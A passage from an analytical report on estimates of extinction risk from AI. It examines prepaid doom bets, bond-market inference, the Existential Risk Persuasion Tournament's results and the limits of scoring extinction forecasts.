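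In 2025 another donor gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation. In return Colbourn promised the donor $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, on condition that more than a billion people were alive on each date. They used a different legal form this time, a deed for a conditional gift, partly in the hope that a court would enforce it. The implied real interest rate is about 20% a year, close to that of his other bets.

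### Betting to be seen

Colbourn has said his main motive for the Grilo bet was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". He hoped the attention it drew would persuade even one more person to take the near-term danger as seriously as he does. He would have preferred to bet against an "effective accelerationist", a supporter of developing AI as fast as possible, because a bet with a fellow member of the effective altruism movement sends a weaker signal. He also thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than one twice as large in 2028.

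Publicity lowers the probability of catastrophe he needed to justify the bet, as it lowers the probability needed in ordinary bets. If the attention was worth €6,700 to him, his break-even probability at 5% interest falls from 40% to zero. His view about PauseAI's needs would also be enough to reduce it to zero, since a donor who thinks €1 now is worth more than €2 later should borrow on Grilo's terms even if nobody is going to die.

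One commenter objected that people present such bets as statements of belief while expecting to lose money and make up the loss in publicity for their cause. If that became common, nobody could use bets to find out what people think. Colbourn denied expecting to lose money. Another reader defended the bet, saying a long argument in the comments was what he had wanted to buy.

The commenter's worry is reasonable, but Colbourn was open about his motives, and the signal he wanted to send was at least partly true. He has promised several times to pay real money if the world survives, so it is hard to believe that he privately thinks the danger is small. But neither these promises nor the odds alone show whether his credence is 20% or 60%.

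Caplan, for his part, treats the shortage of pessimistic bettors as evidence of insincerity. He wrote in 2026 that nobody except Colbourn had tried to make the bet with him since 2017, and that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. If they took their view seriously, he argued, they obviously would. (Colbourn had in fact complained in 2024 that he couldn't get Caplan interested.)

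The argument has some force against people who expect doom very soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the extreme example of someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year. At a real interest rate of zero, a $10 loan costs this person only $5 in expectation. They should want to borrow at any rate below 100%.

For most people who worry about AI, the numbers are much smaller. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, comes to about 0.14% a year. That justifies paying only 0.14 percentage points more interest, which is hardly a reason to borrow. Even a 50% chance of extinction within ten years justifies only about 7 extra points, and unsecured personal loans often cost more than that. A pessimist who is working to prevent extinction may also not want to be financially ruined if that work succeeds. Card players who are losing reason in a similar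 way when they assume that the one card that could save them is still to come.

### The bond market as a bettor

If enough people saved less and borrowed more because they feared extinction, interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) builds on this idea to infer investors' expectations about AI from bond prices. This method is an attractive alternative to a handful of private bets because the sums are enormous and people don't buy government bonds to publicize their views on AI.

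They start from a standard rule in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they may not be alive to enjoy it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. Fear of extinction raises ρ. Hope that AI will make everybody rich raises g, and people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. Both effects raise the interest rate. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

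For a more realistic case, they used published estimates that put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 2% a year at first and 4% a year later. They assumed that such AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise bring growth of 30% a year. Their model gives a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never comes. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI soon, or the market was badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a fortune.

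There is little direct evidence that fear of extinction changes how much people save. Chow and colleagues found a few studies suggesting that people who thought nuclear war was likely saved less during the Cold War, but they rely more on studies of how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

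Interest rates are a poor measure of p(doom). In one model, raising the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so the rate would be almost the same whether investors were optimists or pessimists. Low rates are evidence against the expectation that AI will soon transform the world, which some optimists and pessimists share, but they can't show which group is closer to right about the danger.

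Low rates also don't rule out the more modest estimates. By the rule above, a yearly extinction risk of 0.14% adds about 0.14 percentage points to the interest rate. In 2022 the American 30-year real rate rose by two points, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. No one could pick out the effect of a 10% p(doom) among changes of that size. But their model predicts a rise of 13 points for a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, and no such rise had occurred.

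A pessimist can also doubt that market prices would ever reflect the danger. Chow and colleagues recommend that people with short timelines bet against long-term government bonds, which lose value when rates rise, and mention that Paul Christiano has written about doing so. But the bet is useful only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the profits. If an AI takes over abruptly, that may never happen. Chow and colleagues accept this, but note that it requires both a very sudden takeover and investors with unusually poor foresight. Borrowing avoids the problem, because the borrower gains whether or not anyone else expects the catastrophe.

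More recent research has made the argument harder to apply. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks, although they should have risen if investors took each release as a sign that transformative AI was closer. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

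In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, a fall of this size could mean that investors cut their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points at the average release. That outcome could be either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. The releases may instead have lowered investors' forecasts of ordinary growth. The statistical evidence is also modest. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, the result for the 15 trading days on either side of a release is significant at the 5% level by one method and only at the 10% level by another, and the result for 30 days is not significant.

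Other economists explain falling yields without any change in the risk of extinction. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI that can do most human work pushes the safe interest rate close to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, in which the gains go mainly to owners of risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer. If economists can't agree whether AI should raise or lower interest rates, nobody can confidently infer investors' p(doom) from those rates.

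### Bets that pay while people are alive

The loan problem arises because the pessimist has to be paid before the end. Interest matters much less in an older bet of Yudkowsky's than in the later ones, because the repayment is a hundred times the stake. A commenter on Caplan's post wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he gives that combination less than a 1% chance. The terms also directly address his central claim, that such an AI would kill everyone. But a person could give the combination less than 1% because they think superintelligence will never arrive, and a $10 stake is too small to prove much.

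Under a 2026 proposal, pessimists would bet on policies that would make survival more likely, rather than on extinction itself. Examples include an American moratorium on new data centres and a serious agreement between the United States and China. Pessimists expect money to be more useful to them if such a policy is adopted, because they are more likely to be alive to use it. They should therefore accept odds that other people would refuse when betting that the policy will be adopted.

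Suppose a pessimist thinks a moratorium has a 10% chance of happening, and that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with one and a 20% chance without. They would otherwise have saved the money, so they count only money they will be alive to spend. Each dollar staked on the moratorium costs them an expected 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 cents, and each dollar of potential winnings is worth 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 cents. They break even if they stand to win $2.25 for every dollar staked, whereas someone who ignored extinction would need $9.

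Such a bet is easy to settle, and the pessimist can make it with anyone who doubts that the policy will pass. But an observer can learn little about p(doom) from it. If the observer knew that the bettor gave the moratorium a 10% chance, they could work out from the odds that the bettor thought survival four times as likely with it, but not how likely the bettor thought survival was. The same odds would suit someone who put survival at 4% with a moratorium and 1% without. In practice the observer would not know the 10% figure, and would probably think the bettor was optimistic about the moratorium passing.

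Readers of the proposal raised other problems. Pessimists who want the money for AI safety work may need it most when a policy narrowly fails, or passes but leaves much to do, so they may find it hard to tell which side of the bet to take. Betting that a moratorium will pass also gives whoever takes the other side a reason to lobby against it. And if many pessimists bet on a policy passing, the market price would be too high to be a reliable forecast of its chances.

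### When the debts fall due

Colbourn's debt to Grilo is due in January 2028. If he pays, he will have shown that a person can sincerely expect doom and still keep enough money to repay a debt if it doesn't come, which would make later bets easier to arrange. If he defaults, sceptics will learn to demand more security, although the default could just as well result from a fall in cryptocurrency prices as from unwillingness to pay.

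If people are still alive on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky and Colbourn will owe Caplan money. Caplan can then add two wins to his record, and newspapers may well report that a prophet of AI doom has lost his bet. Colbourn will deserve some embarrassment, because he published high credences for the same years. Yudkowsky said at the start that his side of the bet was not a considered forecast, so it would be unfair to score it as one. Survival until 2030 will count only slightly against people who gave extinction a small chance by 2100.

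A win for Caplan would also not show that AI was safe. Under the 2017 terms, he wins if machines have taken control of every government but left people alive, or if catastrophe arrives on 2 January. If the pessimists won, Caplan would already have paid his $100 and $250, and no one would be left to record the result.

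## Whether a good short-run record supports an extinction estimate

A forecast about next year's AI models can be checked next year, but a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked until after nearly everyone who made it has died. Defenders of stated probabilities therefore argue that if someone has forecast AI progress well, the public should give more weight to that person's estimate of catastrophe. People often judge doctors by their records in this way, but a doctor's next patient resembles the earlier ones. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a test of the inference because the same people answered both short-run questions and questions about extinction.

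### The tournament

In the spring of 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock explained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for extinction. Forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right, and it is hard to find short-run events that stand in for the long-run outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to try to get around both problems. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions, with deadlines ranging from two years away to 2100.

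Participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The medians that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for extinction by AI, 3% and 0.38%, come from the same forecasts. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore reflect different views of how fragile humanity is in general.

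Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, although participants could earn money by persuading one another. Some participants blamed the format. One said that a single forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes and that replies from others usually took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

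The tournament's experts were not representative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Some questions also had very few respondents. Hadshar reports that only five domain experts and about thirty superforecasters answered one question about AI timelines.

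The wording of a question can also change estimates by more than the gap between the groups. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. Even a thousandfold reduction would have lowered the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.003%.

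### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
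| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all came from the rapid improvement of large language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single result of average strength would favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

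Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year, superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' better forecasts about AI may be partly due to a habit of expecting a lot from one's own field, which happened to be right this time.

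Over all 38 questions, the tournament's groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, forecasting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

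The institute then compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so knowing who had scored best would not have helped someone choose between 3% and 0.38%.

### How much 38 questions can show

A weak correlation between people's accuracy scores and their risk estimates could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and luck in the accuracy scores makes any real correlation look smaller. If half the variation in those scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, and the institute could easily have missed it. But a correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in risk estimates, so it would not help much in deciding whom to believe.

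The scores also mix AI with subjects such as nuclear weapons and hydrogen, and many of the questions were easy. The institute says the simple rules did well because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule also shows a weakness in using short-run scores to support extinction estimates. It scored at least as well as individual participants, and it implies that humanity will never die out. Its good score is not evidence for that, because the rule would make the same forecast however great the danger was.

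The outcome of a short-run question can be evidence for worried or unworried forecasters only if the two groups gave different probabilities. According to the tournament's report, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, even though extinction by AI was their largest long-run disagreement.

The questions about AI also test only part of an extinction estimate. Such an estimate combines the chance that very powerful AI will arrive with the chance that it will then kill everyone. Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe in a similar way. Benchmark scores are mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving such AI a 50% chance of existing this century and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it did. If fast progress made them certain it would arrive this century,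 their estimate would rise to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap depends on how well people will be able to control such AI, which no benchmark forecast in the tournament tested.

The next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he doesn't.

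### The later expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Still, the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those made by the heads of AI companies. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

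The panel soon underestimated AI as well. In late 2025 its median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only fifteen problems, which makes the miss less dramatic. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them.

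Superforecasters and experts on the panel usually gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. Their forecasts for artificial general intelligence have since moved close together too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives a median arrival date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives this century. If the two groups still disagree about extinction, different expectations about AI timing are unlikely to be the main reason.

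The institute hopes to find out which panelists are most accurate and then see what they believe about other topics. This is the same inference, but with more questions about AI to support it. It will work only if the institute reports clearly what the panelists meant. In one early question, it asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each of several scenarios in 2030, and reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. One critic's post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, pointed out that a panelist would have answered 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose the slow scenario. The institute corrected its report.

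### From common events to rare ones

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting skill need not carry over from one subject to another. They imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe this, because the two subjects are too different. They think extinction by AI is just as far from anything on which forecasters have a record. They accept that skill at forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later milestones, so they disagree with the defenders only about the last step, from milestones to extinction.

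The leading researchers on superforecasting have made a similar concession. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answer the essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it does not deal with extreme events. Tetlock and his colleagues reply that it was never meant to. The government tournament that made superforecasters famous used questions about events that the question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock's team writes that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero for rarer events, though neither side knows how quickly.

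Even undiminished skill would be of limited help with rare events. Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimate that, to catch half of all real threats, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm in 16% of the cases where there was no threat, and an ordinary forecaster in 31%. If only one case in a thousand were a real threat, almost all of both forecasters' alarms would be false. About one in 320 of the superforecaster's alarms would be real, compared with one in 620 of the ordinary forecaster's.

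Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless defend track records. They argue that anyone who decides which dangers deserve precautions is making probability judgements, whether or not they write the numbers down. They imagine intelligence analysts raising the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% in the autumn of 2019, and ask whether a president would have been more likely to act if the analysts had shown him how accurate their past forecasts were. He probably would have, and with good reason. But the analysts could have watched for warning signs known from earlier pandemics, whereas there are no earlier cases of extinction by AI to learn from.

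### Forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a record can't show whether someone overestimates tail risks, which are events with very low probabilities and very large consequences. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event, and suppose that these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better average logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

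The numbers are so large because G's fault matters only for the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%. If the true probability of such an event is p, G's forecast adds (0.01 − p)² to the expected Brier score. Averaged over all events, G's disadvantage is

0.01³/3 ≈ 0.00000033

per forecast. Luck moves a single Brier score by about 0.2 in either direction, so F's advantage takes a very long time to show.

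But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions. F may get harder ones than G, or simply be unluckier, and this random difference hides the small real one. If both answer the same questions, they give identical forecasts 99% of the time, and their scores on those questions cancel out. Only the rare events are left. The variance of the difference between their scores is then about 0.01⁴/3, and the number of questions required is

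1.645² × (0.01⁴/3) / (0.01³/3)² = 1.645² × 3/0.01² ≈ 81,000

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance. If every question has a true probability below 1%, the divisor 0.01² becomes 0.01, and the answer drops to about 810.

The table gives rounded results for both scoring rules, calculated for this report from Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. Their essay gives only orders of magnitude.

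| Scoring rule | Different questions | Same questions | Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 trillion | 80,000 | 800 |
| Logarithmic | 2 billion | 110,000 | 1,100 |

The results in the last column are especially rough, because only about four or five of the events would happen and each would change the scores a lot. Still, they show that a tournament made up entirely of rare events could detect this kind of exaggeration, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it "empirically undetectable". Their conclusion does hold for the records forecasters actually have, since ordinary tournaments avoid questions with nearly certain answers. The 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project data that Friedman and colleagues analysed would have been far too few, even if all had been about events with less than a 1% chance.

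The same approach shows roughly how many events it would take to choose between the tournament's two medians. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 3% chance and another gives each a 0.38% chance. If none of the events happens, an observer would need about 110 of them to favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1. A tournament organiser could probably find 110 unlikely events in politics and technology. The result would show which forecaster was better at judging such events, but the observer would still have to assume that the same forecaster was better at judging extinction.

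Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration, because the penalty is infinite for giving 0% to something that happens but tiny for giving 1% to something that almost never does. They conclude that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should report the higher end of the range. But someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, rather than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by their true belief. For a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, however, the average is the relevant number, because the expected number of deaths depends on it.

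### People who are repeatedly surprised

The tournament's results give some support to Hickman's view that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress should lose credibility. The superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of extinction by AI, and the four AI results surprised them most. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who paid attention to the tournament's estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because experts in a subject usually forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. The results published a year later weaken that advice, because experts matched superforecasters overall and did better on AI.

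How much credibility a sceptic should lose depends on the reasons for the scepticism. Someone who thinks AI is safe because it will soon stop improving loses their main argument if it keeps improving, but someone who expects rapid progress and thinks the machines will be easy to control loses nothing. The same applies to pessimists whose timelines turn out too short, as *AI 2027* found when it graded its first year. They have less reason to say that powerful AI will arrive soon, but they still have their reasons for thinking that it would be dangerous.

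Hickman goes further and suggests that if Metaculus keeps predicting the pace of AI progress better than others do, its forecasters probably understand what drives it. She also thinks events are starting to show whether AI is more like search engines, which save people time, or nuclear weapons, which require a worldwide response. A good record on the pace of progress would support her first claim, although the Metaculus record on AI is too thin to show much. Such a record would support the second claim only weakly, because people could have predicted the growth in computing power very accurately for decades without learning whether computers would be dangerous.

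A commenter on the tournament's announcement looked instead at the best performers in Scott Alexander's contests. He noticed that three of them, Metaculus, Peter Wildeford and the forecasting group Samotsvety, all put the risk of an AI catastrophe higher than the average superforecaster did. But he warned that he had only three examples, all picked out by Alexander, and that he might have noticed the pattern because his own estimate was also high. The forecasters involved belong to overlapping communities, so their agreement about AI may have little to do with their skill.

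### Yudkowsky's record

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used a pessimist's record to question a high estimate of AI risk. In the spring of 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky began to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel noticed that many people were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) reviewed Yudkowsky's earlier predictions and argued that people should trust his estimate no more than that of anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI for a long time. Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

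Garfinkel had six examples but considered only the first two fairly clear-cut. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to wipe out humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither technology appeared on time. Garfinkel thinks the nanotechnology case is informative despite Yudkowsky's age at the time, because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later belief about AI.

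The other examples depend more on judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a few programmers with little computing power to find a key insight, after which their AI would improve itself and rapidly take over the world. Progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson also made a mistake, in praising a project that tried to build AI by a very different method. Garfinkel also thinks that Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify the credence of around 50% in doom that he remembers having then, and that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on an argument from the mathematics of rational choice. The sixth complaint is that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

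Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better. He later admitted that he had not supported his conclusion about how much people should trust Yudkowsky and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He also said he might drop the one about rational choice, but he still believed the examples showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. A selected list can show that someone makes a certain kind of mistake, but not how often, and nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. A later list would also have to include Yudkowsky's win over Paul Christiano on the Olympiad.

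Neither of Yudkowsky's two clearly failed predictions came with a probability. Garfinkel could count them against him because, like Rodney Brooks's predictions, they had dates. But readers can't tell whether Yudkowsky was 60% or 95% sure of those dates, and being wrong at 95% would have been a much worse mistake.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote the longest answer to Garfinkel. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought a mixed record was unavoidable for anyone who works on a new problem. He argued that people without embarrassing predictions have mostly avoided bold ones. Ngo thought outsiders should let Yudkowsky help them decide which ideas to take seriously, but should adjust his probabilities for overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker may still be a poor judge of how likely his ideas are to be true, because the first person to take a theory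 seriously may have done so out of overconfidence and may since have grown attached to it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the probabilities matter a great deal to people who have to make decisions. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. If that were right, work to prevent extinction by engineered diseases would matter only in the one future in 10,000 in which AI didn't kill everyone anyway. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which would reduce the value of that work by less than half. Ngo answered that people should work out what each serious view of AI implies they should do and look for a compromise, rather than adopt anyone's probabilities directly. He thought the compromise would depend much less on the exact numbers. Shah replied that they would still have to decide how much weight to give each view, and that cutting one view's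 share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of their resources.

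## Forecasts that no outcome will settle

If a forecaster's record on other questions is weak evidence of their accuracy on extinction, the obvious alternative is to score the extinction forecast itself. Four things can prevent that: the date may be too distant, the event may kill everyone who could score the forecast, a warning may prevent the event, or the wording may be too vague to judge.

### Why a forecast goes unscored

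Even an exactly worded forecast can be hard to settle if its date is distant. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. One form of collapse is a world economy that produces less than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. People living through such a collapse could confirm that it had begun, but it would take a million years to confirm that it met the definition.

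Extinction is the only outcome that would leave nobody to score the forecast. Many people's p(doom) also covers catastrophes with survivors, such as a permanent loss of human control. Survivors might be able to score that part of the forecast, but only if the forecaster had given it a separate probability.

Warnings that people act on are hard to score for a different reason. Suppose researchers give AI catastrophe a 20% chance by 2040, governments respond with strict controls, and nothing happens. The outcome is the same whether the controls prevented a disaster or were unnecessary. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues say the aim should be to move from predicting disasters to preventing them, but a forecaster who helps prevent one gets a worse score for it. Bad forecasters can also claim that a catastrophe they predicted didn't happen because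 people heeded the warning.

A forecaster can try to avoid this by giving the risk that would exist if nobody acted. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that this works for asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the overall risk would be near zero, but that wouldn't make deflection unnecessary. The reader doubted that AI has a comparable no-action baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. A forecaster could still give one probability with a particular policy and another without it, but only one of those conditions will come true, so the other forecast will never be scored.

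Forecasts made with and without a policy are also easy to misread. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of forecasting COVID deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is bad, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate. Similarly, a treaty to slow AI might be most likely after a frightening accident, so forecasts of catastrophe could be higher with a treaty than without. Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect at once and everything else stays the same. That question is about the policy's effect, but no outcome can settle it.

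Vague wording is the only fault that forecasters can fix on their own, but a more precise question can miss what they meant to ask. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus forecast of 96% that AI will match human intelligence by 2040. The question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so they agreed with the forecast but thought it mattered little for policy.

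### What survival shows

A forecaster who in 2026 gives extinction a 10% chance by 2100 is spreading that risk over 74 years. At a constant rate, the probability of surviving the first ten years is

0.9^(10/74) ≈ 98.6%

A forecaster who says 1% by 2100 gives humanity about a 99.9% chance of surviving the ten years to 2036. Survival to 2036 would favour that forecast over one of 10% by 2100 by only about 1.013 to 1. "They have been predicting doom for ten years and we are still here" is therefore a poor argument against someone who said 10%.

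Survival is a better argument against someone who gave a high probability and an early date. A forecast of 50% by 2030 implies a 50% chance of survival, and a forecast of 1% implies a 99% chance, so surviving to 2030 would favour the lower forecast by about two to one. If the more pessimistic forecaster then said 50% by 2034 and the other stayed at 1%, surviving another four years would raise the ratio to almost four to one.

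Suppose a pessimist puts the probability of extinction before 2030 at 50% and an optimist puts it at 1%. Extinction would favour the pessimist's forecast by 50 to 1, but no one would be left to notice. Survival would favour the optimist's forecast by about 2 to 1, even if 50% was the right probability and the optimist had underestimated the risk by a factor of 50. It is still right to count survival as evidence, because survival is more likely if the risk is low. But since survivors can only see the final outcome count against the pessimist, the pessimist can gain credibility only from other events.

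It also spoils the scoring rules. A proper rule rewards honesty because the forecaster pays for errors in both directions. Someone with a credence of p in extinction, who reports f and cares only about scores they will live to see, has an expected Brier penalty of

(1 − p) × f²

The penalty no longer includes a term for extinction, so for any p below 100% it is smallest when f is zero. The same is true of the logarithmic score. A person who privately puts the probability at 30% has the same incentive to say 0% as a person who puts it at one in a million.

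### Extinction questions on the platforms

Traders on Manifold face the same incentive. Someone who buys "yes" on human extinction can never use the winnings, but a "no" bet pays out in every future where the trader can use them. Even a trader who thinks extinction is 20% likely should buy "no" at almost any price, which pushes the site's probability below what traders believe.

Few traders will bother to push the price of "yes" to zero. If "yes" for 2100 costs 0.04 mana, "no" costs 0.96 and pays 1 mana after 74 years, a return of about 0.06% a year. A few worried or mischievous traders could therefore raise the price, and nobody would be willing to correct it. Prepaid bets avoid the problem of worthless winnings by paying the pessimist first, but an ordinary "yes" share pays only after the catastrophe.

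Metaculus rewards forecasters with points, which would be worthless to them if humans went extinct. Users have joked about entering low probabilities on extinction questions because nobody will be around to deduct the points. The site's forecast for human extinction before 2100 has been 0.3% at one time and 0.5% at another.

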